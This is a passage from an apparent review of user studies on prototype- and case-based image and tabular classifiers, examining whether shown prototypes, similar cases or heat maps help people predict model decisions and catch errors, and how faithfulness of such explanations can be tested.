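| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 points |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 points |
| GradCAM with example photographs | 83.2% | 63.2% | 20.0 points |
| BagNet with example photographs | 83.6% | 55.6% | 28.0 points |

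With every method, people believed more than half of the wrong predictions, which is over-reliance. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to treat evidence as support for what one already believes or has just heard. People may also have assumed that a bird classifier usually works, as this ProtoPNet did on 79.9% of ordinary test photographs, and so accepted most of its answers whatever the explanation looked like.

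The gap between the two columns is more informative than either column alone, because a general willingness to believe the model raises both. ProtoPNet's gap of 19.6 points means that its prototypes helped people spot errors a little, though people still did no better than chance on the wrong predictions. ProtoTree's explanations barely helped at all.

The last two rows come from the supplementary material for *HIVE*. Adding example photographs mainly made people more willing to believe correct predictions, and widened the gap to at least the size of ProtoPNet's. The rows involve different networks and participants, so small differences between them mean little. Still, three ordinary photographs of the predicted species, which played no part in the prediction, seem to have been about as useful for spotting errors as ProtoPNet's matched parts. If so, the benefit of seeing cases doesn't depend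 on the network using them to make its prediction.

### Choosing among four species

In the main task, participants saw explanations for four possible species side by side and chose the one they thought was correct. Guessing would give 25%. On photographs the model had classified correctly, people scored 71.2% with GradCAM, 54.5% with ProtoPNet, 45.6% with BagNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree.

GradCAM's lead is poor evidence that heat maps explain better than cases. Kim and colleagues scaled the four heat maps together, so people could see which species had stronger evidence. They removed the similarity scores, weights and totals from ProtoPNet's display and shuffled the prototypes, because they wanted to know what people themselves found similar. ProtoPNet's participants therefore had to judge the strength of the evidence from the pictures.

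When the network explained with GradCAM was wrong, people identified the true species 26.4% of the time, about as often as by guessing. But when Kim and colleagues asked which species the network had chosen, people answered correctly 53.6% of the time. People could partly work out the network's choice from the maps, but not whether that choice was correct.

Kim and colleagues did not test whether people could catch mistakes by ProtoPNet or ProtoTree, because they used only photographs that these models had classified correctly. The correct species was therefore always the one the model chose, so the 54.5% indirectly measures how well people predicted the model's choice. Each ProtoPNet participant judged only four photographs because the explanations were so complex.

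ProtoTree had to be simplified even more, because its tree has 511 decision points and up to ten steps per photograph, which overwhelmed people in pilot studies. Participants therefore made only the last two decisions, judging each time whether a prototype was present in the photograph. They scored little better than chance. Confusion about trees was not the cause, since participants who were asked the same kind of question about a simple tree for sorting fruit correctly judged whether its answer was right 86.5% of the time. In another version, participants looked for the first step of ProtoTree's reasoning that they disagreed with, and their judgements of its predictions were right 52.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

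### A clear rule and an unclear likeness

People seem to have understood ProtoPNet's rule well enough. They rated how similar each prototype looked to its matching region on a scale from 1 to 4. Prototypes of the species they accepted averaged 2.9, and those of the species they rejected averaged 2.0 in one task and 2.1 in the other. Like the network, they favoured the species with the closest matches. If they often reached a different answer, it was probably because their judgments of similarity differed from the network's similarity scores.

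For ProtoTree, the correlation between people's ratings and the network's similarity scores was 0.06, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This quantifies the mismatch that Hoffmann and colleagues had illustrated with altered photographs.

For ProtoPNet, the correlations were −0.25 in one task and −0.52 in the other, and neither was statistically significant. Kim and colleagues treat a negative correlation as agreement, presumably because the network's best match has rank 1 and its weakest has rank 10, so −0.52 would suggest moderate agreement. But the reported p-values are what ten data points would give, and with so few points only a strong correlation could reach significance. The test therefore can't show whether people and ProtoPNet agree somewhat or not at all.

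### What happens when people see the scores

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili, 2023) raises several objections to HIVE. It tested only two part-prototype models, both on the same dataset. It relied on graded ratings, which are unreliable when people disagree about what each grade means. It used species labels to judge prototypes, although there was no evidence that participants knew the differences between 200 species. It showed prototypes as rectangles, which can include parts of the bird that the heat map does not highlight. Finally, it sorted the prototypes by class and hid their scores, although the models compute their answers from the scores for prototypes of every class.

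The objections about scale, ratings and rectangles are fair. The one about species labels is weaker, because people who use an explanation to check a prediction usually don't know the species either. The last objection matters most, because hiding the scores tests whether people see the similarities that the network computed, rather than whether they can follow the calculation when given the scores.

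Davoodi and colleagues compared six part-prototype models on birds, cars and seven groups of cats, dogs and their relatives. The six include two not yet discussed: Deformable ProtoPNet, which lets the pieces of a prototype shift position, and SPARROW, which trains its prototypes to be distinct and narrow. The participants, again from Mechanical Turk, first had to pass a qualification test.

| Model | Prototypes judged acceptable | Matches judged similar | Decisions predicted correctly |
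|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | – |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |

The first column records people's opinions about single prototypes. They imagined someone pointing to the marked region and saying that the picture showed a bird, a car or a lion because of that part. A clear view of a bird's head passes this test even if it doesn't help tell one warbler from another.

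For the second column, people saw two pairs at a time, each showing one of the model's most important prototypes for a photograph next to the region it matched. They could answer that one, both or neither of the pairs contained similar regions. Always choosing just one pair would have given an average of 50%, so scores of 32% to 43% mean that people answered "neither" more often than "both". Davoodi and colleagues conclude that none of the models does well here, which agrees with the low correlation for ProtoTree in HIVE.

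Only the third column measures how well people predict the model's decisions. Participants saw a photograph and the ten prototypes with the highest similarity scores, then guessed which class the model had chosen. Judging by these figures, people understand four of the five models very well.

### Reading the answer off a score sheet

In the prediction task, people saw a picture of each prototype with its class number and a confidence value, which was its similarity score as a percentage of the highest score. The prototypes were listed from highest to lowest confidence. The instructions explained that the model picks a class according to how similar its prototypes are and how often they appear, and told people to look at the class numbers.

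Suppose the ten class numbers, from the top, are 17, 17, 42, 17, 17, 17, 8, 17, 42 and 103, and the confidences fall gradually from 100% to 64%. Anyone can predict that the model chose class 17 without looking at the photographs or knowing whether the classes are birds or cars.

The other results suggest that many participants did something like this. People found only 40.4% of ProtoPNet's leading matches similar, yet predicted 96.0% of its decisions. If their predictions had depended on seeing a resemblance, they should have made more errors. In HIVE, where the scores were hidden, people picked ProtoPNet's choice from four species only 54.5% of the time. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, people who saw single examples did no better than guessing between two species. The scores may not account for the whole difference, because the studies also used different photographs, networks and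 participant screening. Repeating the prediction task with the pictures blanked out would test this directly. If people still predicted about 96% of the decisions, that would mean the pictures had contributed almost nothing.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that language models standing in for human participants can predict a classifier's decisions without using the explanation. A correct prediction is evidence of understanding only if the person had to use the explanation to make it.

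Davoodi and colleagues also showed people only the photographs for which the model still chose the same class when it used just its top ten prototypes. This is a sensible way to avoid displays that leave out the deciding evidence, but it also removes the decisions that would have been hardest to predict from ten prototypes. On birds, only 12% of ProtoPool's decisions stayed the same with ten prototypes, and 39% with 100 of its 202. So even the 48.8% comes from a small group of unusually favourable decisions.

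ProtoPNet and Deformable ProtoPNet passed this filter for most photographs. Soria and colleagues' explanations needed hundreds of ProtoPNet's prototypes to guarantee a bird's classification, because a guarantee has to hold whatever the scores of the prototypes left out. The filter ignores those prototypes, so the two results don't conflict.

The prediction task shows that people can follow the final stage of ProtoPNet, at least when each prototype belongs to one class. For ProtoPool, the display listed three classes for each prototype, so a participant had to weigh 30 class numbers instead of ten. A design can therefore be too hard to follow even when people are shown the scores. But the task begins after the feature extractor has run, so it doesn't show that people could predict ProtoPNet's output for a new photograph without seeing its scores. Kim and colleagues mention a stricter study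 by another research group, which tested heat maps. Participants first learned from examples of a model's predictions and explanations, then predicted its output for a new image without seeing an explanation.

Davoodi and colleagues left ProtoTree out of the prediction task because its tree doesn't fit the format. They add that HIVE found the tree structure interpretable to people, which somewhat overstates the result. HIVE's participants understood a small tree about fruit, but they did little or no better than chance when they had to judge ProtoTree's own decisions.

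Davoodi and colleagues trained a TesNet with one prototype for each of the seven groups of animals. It was about 88% accurate, although the prototypes looked very little like the regions they matched. They explain that the model classifies a photograph correctly as long as it is closer to the right prototype than to the other six, however different the two look. A display of seven prototypes would be easy to read, and people could predict the model's decisions from its scores, but the pictures could still mislead them about what the model had found.

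### Recognising what a prototype shows

*Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues, 2022) used a version of the game "Guess Who?" in which 15 people saw the prototypes for a class and tried to name it. The ten classes came from ImageNet so that nobody needed expert knowledge. People named 98% of the classes correctly from ProtoPNet's prototypes and 55% from ProtoTree's.

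This measures whether people recognise the contents of a picture. ProtoPNet's prototypes for a snowmobile are pieces of snowmobile photographs, and some show the whole vehicle, so we should expect a high score. Participants did not have to predict how the model would classify an image. In a second part, they judged whether each prototype was useful for identifying its class. Only 27% of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 20% of ProtoTree's counted as fully useful.

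ProtoTree scored 55% even though Davoodi and colleagues' participants found nearly 90% of its prototypes acceptable one at a time. People can recognise every prototype and still be unable to predict the final answer, because ProtoTree shares prototypes between classes and the early ones on a path may have little to do with that answer. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues describe a path to "snowmobile" whose prototypes suggested an aeroplane until the last one, which showed snow.

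*DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing the model itself. The DisParQ model learns prototypes for parts, such as a wheel or a wing, without class labels, and assigns each image patch to exactly one of them. In the study, 120 people saw the image patches that best matched a prototype. They then looked at a new image with four marked regions and chose the region that belonged to the prototype, or "none of the above". The correct answer was the region where the model had located the prototype. The study compared DisParQ with PIP-Net and CFM, which builds its concepts on a network trained with images and text.

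| Images | DisParQ | PIP-Net | CFM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 65.0% | 63.6% | 50.0% |
| Cars | 72.9% | 63.6% | 56.7% |
| PartImageNet (varied animals and objects) | 69.3% | 53.2% | 48.6% |
| All | 69.1% | 60.1% | 51.5% |

Guessing would be right at most 25% of the time, so people could often predict where a prototype would match. The test is a good one because it uses new images, takes the correct answer from the model, and has no score sheet to read. Its prototypes were also among the four most important for some prediction. Even so, people were wrong about nearly a third of DisParQ's matches.

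They predicted only one step in the model's processing and never had to say which class it would choose. In DisParQ, that choice depends on another small network, which combines the parts into a description of the whole image. Like the consistency score, the region task concerns only where a prototype responds, so people can choose the correct region even if they are wrong about why the prototype responds there.

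### Ratings can point the other way

Participants in the DisParQ study also rated, from 1 to 5, how consistently each prototype showed the same feature. These ratings are opinions, and Pardyl and colleagues told people that there were no right or wrong answers. Overall, DisParQ came first in both the ratings and the region task, but the two measures favored it over PIP-Net on different datasets. On birds, people rated DisParQ's prototypes significantly more consistent than PIP-Net's but located them hardly any better. On PartImageNet, they gave all three models similarly low ratings but located DisParQ's prototypes 16 percentage points more often than PIP-Net's. A researcher with only the ratings would have misjudged where DisParQ helped. Hase and Bansal found a similar mismatch between ratings and performance with text and tabular data.

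People are also unreliable judges of their own understanding. In HIVE, participants rated their understanding of the method's reasoning at an average of 3.7 out of 5 after the introduction and 3.8 after the task. The average fell to 3.5 after they saw their results. One participant was surprised to have scored little better than chance and had expected to have "a good idea of the model". Several others had also expected to do better, and nobody mentioned doing better than expected.

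Participants still wanted the explanations, although these had done little to help them recognise mistakes. Kim and colleagues asked how accurate a model without explanations would have to be before people would use it instead of the one they had just tried. On average, people wanted an extra 6.2 percentage points of accuracy for identifying birds and 10.9 points for self-driving cars, so they valued explanations more where mistakes are more dangerous. These figures measure preference and are not evidence that the explanations work.

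Much of the user study in Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues' *ProDG* (2026) is of the same kind. ProDG takes a trained classifier and uses an image generator to make pictures that strongly activate particular features in it. These pictures serve as post hoc prototypes and don't correspond to any training example. Participants rated how similar the prototypes looked to the input and how well the prototypes went together, and chose which method's prototypes best explained the recognition of an image. They also ranked ProDG and two competitors, EPIC and InfoDisent, on how well each reflected the model's decision process. ProDG had the best average rank, but participants had no independent knowledge of that process, so they could only judge which explanation was more convincing.

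In the one task that had a correct answer, people chose which of two explanations better matched a photograph. One explanation came from classes that the classifier had strongly activated, and the other came from classes picked at random. On ImageNet, people were right 73% of the time with ProDG, 59% with InfoDisent and 57% with EPIC, compared with 50% for guessing. Borycki and colleagues take this to mean that ProDG improves understanding of the model's predictions. But anyone who can see that a photograph shows a tortoise can choose pictures of tortoises over pictures of something else without knowing anything about the classifier. Borycki and colleagues also don't state how many people took part.

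### Predicting when a car will fail

The most direct recent attempt to test whether prototypes help people foresee mistakes uses a program that drives a simulated racing car. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026) presents a method that automatically selects one real driving situation as the prototype for each type of action, such as accelerating or turning left. The program then chooses its actions with the help of similarity scores, which it computes with essentially the same formula as ProtoPNet.

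Two groups of 25 people looked at 20 situations and predicted, on a five-point scale, whether the car would drive safely. One group saw the prototypes, while the other read that the car had learned from millions of simulations and that no explanation was available. The car drove safely in the ten situations from the normal track and failed in the other ten, which came from a modified track with new types of road and red obstacles.

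On the normal track, both groups gave similar ratings. On the modified track, the group with prototypes gave lower, more accurate safety ratings, while the other group tended to be too optimistic. Vamshi and Yang conclude that prototypes help people anticipate failures. They report no significance test for this difference, so it is hard to tell how reliable it is with 25 people in each group.

The choice of situations is a bigger problem, because every familiar scene was safe and every altered scene ended in failure. A person who distrusted anything unusual would have been right every time without knowing how the program drives. The prototypes may have helped by showing what an ordinary road looks like, which made the red obstacles stand out. That would be a useful warning, but a few ordinary pictures of the track might have worked just as well. The sentence about millions of simulations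 could also have made the comparison group more confident. A stronger test would include altered scenes that the car handles safely and familiar ones in which it crashes, and would show the comparison group some ordinary pictures of the track.

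## Do people decide better when they are shown similar cases?

Experiments that score people's decisions against the true label measure how useful a display is, and the benefit may have little to do with transparency. For example, a person who has never heard of a Caspian tern can learn what one looks like from five labelled photographs, and may then notice that a bird the model labels a Caspian tern has the wrong beak. This person has learned about terns from the photographs without learning anything about the model.

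### What a gain over unaided work can show

Barnett and colleagues reported in *NEJM AI* in 2024 that clinicians classified EEGs (recordings of the brain's electrical activity) more accurately with the help of an interpretable prototype model. A result like this supports giving clinicians the model, but it is weak evidence that the prototypes helped if the clinicians also see the model's label, because an accurate label can raise their accuracy by itself.

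In a hypothetical study, radiologists working alone judge 60 of 100 scans correctly, while others who see a model's label and three similar cases judge 75 correctly. The gain of 15 scans is consistent with two opposite explanations of how the cases affected the radiologists' decisions.

| What the radiologists see | Correct if the cases help | Correct if the cases do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Scan only | 60 | 60 |
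| Scan and label | 65 | 80 |
| Scan, label and cases | 75 | 75 |
| **Effect of adding the cases** | **+10** | **−5** |

An experiment can't distinguish these accounts without the group in the middle row. A fourth group, shown the label with random cases of the same class, would test whether the cases' similarity to the scan matters.

Studies that compare separate groups need many participants, and specialists are scarce. Six radiologists tested Proto-Caps, a prototype-based model for medical images. Splitting them into three groups would leave two in each, and ordinary differences in skill could easily hide the effect of the cases. With so few people, each radiologist would have to work under all three conditions, reading different scans in each.

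### Nearest examples and heat maps

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, did include a label-only group. They asked 320 people recruited online to accept or reject the labels that an ordinary network gave to everyday photographs. Half worked with ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes include many everyday objects, and the other half with 120 breeds of dog.

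Everyone saw the photograph, the network's label and its confidence. The control group saw nothing else. Three other groups also saw a heat map, made by a different method for each group. The last group also saw the three training photographs of the predicted class that were nearest to the input in the network's latent space. The network did not use these photographs to classify the input, so they were post hoc explanations.

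The table gives the results for ordinary photographs, half of which the network had labelled wrongly. The gap is the difference between the two percentages, as in HIVE.

| Images | Shown with label and confidence | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Nothing more | 85.6% | 39.2% | 46 points |
| ImageNet | GradCAM heat map | 89.1% | 40.6% | 49 points |
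| ImageNet | Three nearest examples | 89.3% | 36.7% | 53 points |
| Dogs | Nothing more | 75.1% | 58.3% | 17 points |
| Dogs | GradCAM heat map | 77.9% | 60.5% | 17 points |
| Dogs | Three nearest examples | 79.6% | 67.0% | 13 points |

On ImageNet, the examples helped people accept right labels and reject wrong ones. When the network mistook a bee-eater for a lorikeet, for instance, the nearest lorikeets had a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked. On dogs, the examples made people more willing to accept labels, whether right or wrong. The nearest examples often showed a breed that looked almost identical to the true one, and most people could not tell the two apart.

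The full test also included adversarial images, which are photographs altered almost invisibly to make the network fail. Over all the ImageNet images, people with examples were right 76.1% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the control group, which saw only the label, and between 72.1% and 73.9% for the three heat maps. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen report that the lead over two of the heat maps was statistically significant, but report no such result for the lead over the control group. One of those two heat maps marked the most conspicuous object independently of the classifier, yet people did about as well with it as with GradCAM. On dogs, people with examples did significantly worse than the control group, at 57.2% compared with 61.7%.

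Two thirds of the labels in the full test were wrong, far more than the network's usual share. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen therefore also weighted the results for ordinary photographs by how often each kind of image occurs in the original dataset. With this weighting, accuracy was highest with examples on dogs as well. Accuracy with examples was 82.9%, slightly above the 81.1% a computer would achieve by accepting every label with a confidence of at least 50%.

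The reversal comes from changing the mix of images, since people answered the same way as before. Most labels in the original dataset are right, so a display that makes people more trusting raises accuracy there and lowers it in a test with many wrong labels. The gap does not depend on this mix in the same way, and for dogs it was smaller with the examples than without them.

Before every question, all participants, including the control group, read a short definition of the predicted class and saw three random training photographs of it. The experiment therefore measured the effect of showing the nearest examples in addition to random ones. The nearest examples helped on ImageNet but made decisions worse on the dog images.

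### When the cases cast the votes

The examples might be more useful if they had determined the prediction. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, tested this with classifiers that label an input by comparing it with training photographs. In the simplest, the 20 photographs nearest to the input vote on its label. Two others, EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr, rerank the 50 nearest photographs by how well each one's five best-matching patches fit patches of the input, and the top 20 then vote.

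Participants in the EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr groups saw up to five of the photographs that had counted toward the predicted label, with boxes marking the matching patches. Other groups saw the same kind of display without the boxes, and a control group saw only the label and confidence of an ordinary network, ResNet-50. Each group had about 60 people, and half of the predictions they judged were wrong.

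| Shown with label and confidence | Correct decisions, ImageNet | Correct decisions, birds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more (ResNet-50) | 81.6% | 65.5% |
| Nearest photographs | 75.8% | 64.8% |
| EMD-Corr, boxes hidden | 77.7% | 64.1% |
| EMD-Corr, boxes visible | 78.9% | 67.6% |
| CHM-Corr, boxes hidden | 77.6% | 65.7% |
| CHM-Corr, boxes visible | 77.2% | 69.7% |

On ImageNet, people did best with no explanation. But Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen point out that each group judged a different classifier's predictions on different images. ResNet-50's mistakes may have been easier to spot. The same problem weakens the favourable result on birds, where both designs with visible boxes beat the control group.

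Comparing visible with hidden boxes is safer because the classifier and the method of choosing photographs stay the same. On birds, showing the boxes significantly raised people's accuracy, by 3.5 percentage points for EMD-Corr and 4.0 for CHM-Corr. On ImageNet, the boxes made no significant difference. Without boxes, the bird photographs whose labels the classifier had counted were no more useful to people than another network's label shown without photographs.

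Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen suspect that some boxes helped by landing on the background, which made people doubt the prediction. If they are right, people were using the explanation to learn about the model as well as about birds. Their experiment did not test this, but it would be easy to check whether people reject more predictions when more boxes miss the bird.

They also estimated what would happen if the computer decided the images it was confident about and people decided the rest. On ImageNet, this raised accuracy by 2.5 points for both CHM-Corr and ResNet-50 with no explanation. On birds, the team using CHM-Corr reached 86.3%, which was 0.8 points better than CHM-Corr alone but still below the 87.4% ResNet-50 reached alone.

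### Showing the likely rivals

All the displays so far showed only examples of the predicted class. Someone who sees five Caspian terns next to a photograph of another kind of tern has no way to know that a closely related species would match better. In *PCNN*, Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) replaced four of the five examples with the nearest photographs from the next four most probable species. They showed the original display to 33 people and the new one to 27, and drew the predictions for both groups from the same 300 correct and 300 incorrect ones.

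The table lists their results alongside the 2022 results for birds. The two studies used different participants and classifiers, so only rows from the same study are directly comparable. The first figure for nearest photographs is calculated from the group's overall accuracy.

| Study | Shown | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen | Label and confidence only | 89.9% | 58.8% | 31 points |
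| | Nearest photographs | about 96% | 66.8% | about 30 points |
| | CHM-Corr, boxes visible | 86.0% | 46.5% | 39 points |
| Nguyen, Chen and colleagues | Five examples of the predicted species | 91.0% | 77.7% | 13 points |
| | One example from each of five species | 79.8% | 50.7% | 29 points |

People made the right decision 64.6% of the time when they also saw examples of rival species, up from 54.6% when they saw only examples of the predicted species. They became more sceptical of every prediction, but the gap between how often they accepted correct and wrong predictions grew, which shows that they also became better at telling the two apart. This is good evidence that the choice of cases matters. It does not show that examples from five species are better than no examples, because no group saw the label alone. Seeing only the predicted species may have made people's decisions worse, and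 adding the rivals may have done no more than reverse that effect.

The benefit also depends on how often the model is wrong. This classifier labelled 88.6% of the test photographs correctly, so it would mislabel about 114 of 1,000 ordinary photographs. If people behaved as they did in the experiment, they would catch about 25 of those errors with the original display, but also reject about 80 correct predictions. With five species, they would catch 56 errors and reject about 179 correct predictions.

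Overall accuracy would then be about 83% with the original display and 76% with the new one, while accepting every prediction would give 88.6%. With the new display, people would catch 31 more errors but raise 99 more false alarms, which might be acceptable for diagnosing tumours but not for identifying birds. These figures are rough, because people would probably become less suspicious if they met errors less often. Still, a ten-point gain on a test where half the predictions are wrong does not imply the same gain in ordinary use.

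### Propaganda, incomes and loans

People can read cases made of text or table entries, which ought to make them easier to compare. In *PROTOTEX*, Das, Gupta and colleagues (2022) asked people whether sentences from news articles contained propaganda. The model had classified ten of the 20 test sentences correctly and ten incorrectly, and participants knew to expect it to be wrong half the time. Some participants saw the five training sentences nearest to the model's most influential prototypes, with or without the model's prediction.

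People working without help were right 59% of the time. With either display they did worse, but better than another group shown five random sentences, who were right 44% of the time. Beating random sentences is a low standard, because those sentences made people less accurate.

Das and colleagues then estimated results for hypothetical models of different accuracy by varying the proportions of responses to right and wrong predictions. With both examples and predictions, people would be right 26% of the time if the model were always wrong, 67% if it were right three quarters of the time, and 84% if it were always right. Das and colleagues conclude that the explanations help if the model is accurate enough. But these results could also occur if people relied on the prediction and ignored the examples. Anyone who always copied a model that was right three quarters of the time would score 75%,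 higher than the 67% estimated for people who saw both. A group that saw only the prediction would have shown how much the examples contributed.

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, found a more encouraging result. They asked 26 people to think aloud while predicting incomes and classifying biographies with a model's help. One kind of explanation scored how much each feature contributed to the prediction. The other showed two similar training examples, with the model's prediction and the true answer for each. The feature scores led people to follow wrong predictions and left them no more accurate than without the model. When shown examples, people followed wrong predictions less often, and people and model together did better than either alone.

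The recordings suggest why. People overrode the model when they had a strong view of the answer, when the explanation relied on a feature they thought irrelevant, or when they suspected that the model could not handle certain kinds of case. The examples interfered less with people forming their own view, sometimes gave them new ideas about which features mattered, and could signal that a prediction was unreliable. These mechanisms are plausible, but the sample was small and unusual. Nearly three quarters of the participants had graduate degrees, and 42% considered themselves experts in machine learning. Chen, Liao and colleagues also note that having to speak may have made people engage more.

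A larger experiment with the right control found no clear benefit. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) divided 288 people into six groups and asked them to approve or refuse loan applications. One group worked unaided. Another saw a model's prediction, its confidence and its accuracy on test data. The other four groups saw the same information plus one type of explanation each: similar applicants, feature scores, an if-then rule, or altered versions of the application that would have changed the prediction. After eight practice applications with feedback, each person decided eight more, five of which the model predicted correctly.

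Accuracy did not differ significantly between the six groups. Altered applications came closest to helping, but their effect missed the strict significance threshold that Cau and Spano set because they were testing several hypotheses. With about 48 people in each group and eight decisions per person, the experiment could have missed a small benefit from similar applicants, though probably not a large one. The model's confidence had a much clearer effect. People followed confident predictions more often and found those decisions easier.

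Unlike Chen, Liao and colleagues, Cau and Spano labelled the three similar applicants with the model's predictions instead of the true outcomes. This could matter because a model that had wrongly refused all three would look consistent, whereas the true outcomes would show its mistakes. The difference may have been small in practice, because models of this type usually reproduce the labels of their own training examples. Cau and Spano also chose the similar applicants by a simple comparison of application details, so the examples did not show how the model had weighed those details.

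Other results on tabular data are mixed. Chen, Liao and colleagues cite an experiment in which Wang and Yin found that examples were worse than feature scores at helping people rely on a model only when it was right. Cau and Spano report that in their earlier work on stock trading, a confident but wrong model misled people more when it came with examples than with rules or feature scores. The effect of cases evidently depends on the task and on which cases people see, so these experiments together don't support a general claim that examples improve decisions.

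### Preferring an explanation and deciding well with it

*EUCA* (2021) describes a study by Cai and colleagues of 1,150 people who used an online drawing game in which a computer guesses what they have drawn. Those who saw similar drawings felt they understood the system better and thought it was more capable. Contrasting drawings did not always have this effect, partly because they revealed the system's limitations. A developer who wants users to notice those limitations might reasonably prefer to show contrasting drawings.

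Van der Waa and colleagues compared rule-based explanations with example-based ones in 2021. According to *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), both kinds were persuasive and often made people rely more on the model's predictions, including wrong ones.

In 2020 Buçinca and colleagues found that people's preferences between explanations change with the task. According to *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), people trusted examples more than rules in a proxy task, an artificial exercise that stands in for real use, but trusted rules more when they made actual decisions with the system's help. Their performance did not differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation. Cau and Spano add that participants who received the system's predictions, with or without explanations, answered more accurately than those who had no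 help, as we would expect if most of the improvement came from the predictions rather than the explanations.

Similar cases can also change how people see a mistake without helping them correct it. In a 2021 study of 184 people, Kenny and colleagues found that post hoc cases mainly affected how participants thought about misclassifications. In *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting*, Kenny, Delaney and Keane (2023) tested whether marking the matching regions helps. They showed 163 people 24 wrong labels, each with the nearest training image, and asked them to rate each label's correctness from 1 to 5. Boxes marked the matching regions for half of the images.

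The boxes had little effect overall. One of the reported differences is between two sets of images that both had boxes, so it doesn't measure the boxes' effect. Kenny, Delaney and Keane also analysed ambiguous images, such as a pot pie decorated with lemons that the network had labelled "lemon". In one of the two sets, people rated the labels of four such images at 3.04 on average with boxes and 2.83 without. The researchers chose this comparison after seeing the data, and the difference was significant only in a one-tailed test, which checks for an effect in only one direction.

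They describe the higher ratings as appropriate because the box shows that the network was looking at the lemon. That is a fair reading of the pot pie example, but all 24 labels counted as errors, so by the usual measure the boxes made people slightly more tolerant of wrong answers. A person deciding whether to accept the label would need to know what it was for, because "lemon" reasonably describes part of the picture but doesn't name the dish.

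*Cases are King* (Gates, Leake and Wilkerson, 2023) studied how to present cases to users of a case-based system with no neural network. The system predicted whether people leaving a pub were over the legal alcohol limit for driving. It always showed the most similar past case. Sometimes it added a table or a short text listing the similarities and differences, and sometimes it added a counterexample, the most similar case with the opposite outcome. The 89 participants rated how informative and convincing each explanation was and whether they would trust the system in future.

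Adding the counterexample lowered the ratings on the five-point scales to between 0.3 and 0.4 points below those for the display with a table. The nearest case was also more convincing alone than with a counterexample. Gates and colleagues call the counterexample's effect detrimental. They had expected the opposite, since a contrary case shows where the boundary between the outcomes lies.

That verdict may be too harsh. About half of the system's 12 predictions were wrong, which participants did not know, so it could have been useful for the display to make the system less convincing. In the experiment with five bird species, contrary cases made people reject more correct predictions but catch more than twice as many wrong ones. Gates and colleagues asked participants for ratings, not decisions, so their results cannot show whether the counterexample helped anyone recognise when the system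 had wrongly declared a driver fit to drive.

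## Which tests separate real transparency from a story told afterwards?

Nauta and Seifert (2023) argue in *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers* that the reasoning a part-prototype model displays is correct by design, and that only the pictures of the prototypes need checking. Such a model computes its answer from similarity scores. They consider its reasoning correct because the same function makes the prediction and produces the explanation, whereas a post hoc method adds a separate explanation function to a finished model.

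The equation holds only for the last step of the calculation. Nauta and Seifert acknowledge that explanations from part-prototype models omit the feature extractor's calculations by design. Scanner brightness and JPEG compression affect the result through those calculations. The model's design guarantees that the woodpecker's head prototype added 7.669 points to the total, but not that the head's shape or colour had anything to do with those points.

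Jacovi and Goldberg think built-in explanations should have to pass the same tests as post hoc ones. They also think a test of faithfulness should not depend on correct labels, because an explanation has to account for the model's mistakes too. In their view, every explanation simplifies, so each will fail on some input. They consider it more useful to know for which tasks and inputs an explanation is faithful enough to rely on.

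Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed in 2017 to sort evaluations by who takes part. At the first level, a computer measures some property of the explanation without human participants. At the second, ordinary people do a simplified task, and at the third, specialists do their real work. Each level costs more than the one before, so it makes sense to go in that order and reject explanations that fail a computer check before asking radiologists to test them. But a computer can only establish that a case influenced the answer, so testing whether anyone understands how it did so requires people.

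### Changing the cases

The most direct test is to remove, replace or relabel a case and see whether the output changes by the amount the case's weight implies. Suppose a network labels a scan by a weighted vote of four stored cases. G and H are malignant, with weights of 0.5 and 0.2. J and K are benign, with weights of 0.2 and 0.1. Malignant gets 70% of the vote. When a case is deleted, the remaining weights are scaled up proportionally to add up to 1, so deleting G leaves malignant with (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 40%.

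| Change to the file | Malignant, if the cases vote | Malignant, if a program fetched the cases afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 70% |
| Delete G | 40% | 70% |
| Relabel G as benign | 20% | 70% |
| Replace G with a malignant case only as close as H | 57% | 70% |
| Delete K | 78% | 70% |

In the last column, an ordinary network assigned malignant a probability of 70% before the program looked for similar cases, so changing the file cannot affect that probability.

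A deletion test should measure how much the output changes, as well as whether the answer changes. Deleting K should raise the malignant share by 8 points without changing the answer. Deleting the woodpecker's head prototype should lower the winning total from 32.736 to 25.067, still well above the rival's 16.886. A tester who checked only the predicted species would wrongly conclude that the head had contributed nothing.

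The effect of changing several cases at once has to be calculated directly. Deleting G alone lowers malignant by 30 points and deleting H alone lowers it by 7.5, but deleting both removes all 70 points because no malignant case is left. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that tests of this kind often assume the parts of an input contribute independently. Making the same assumption about cases would give the wrong prediction here.

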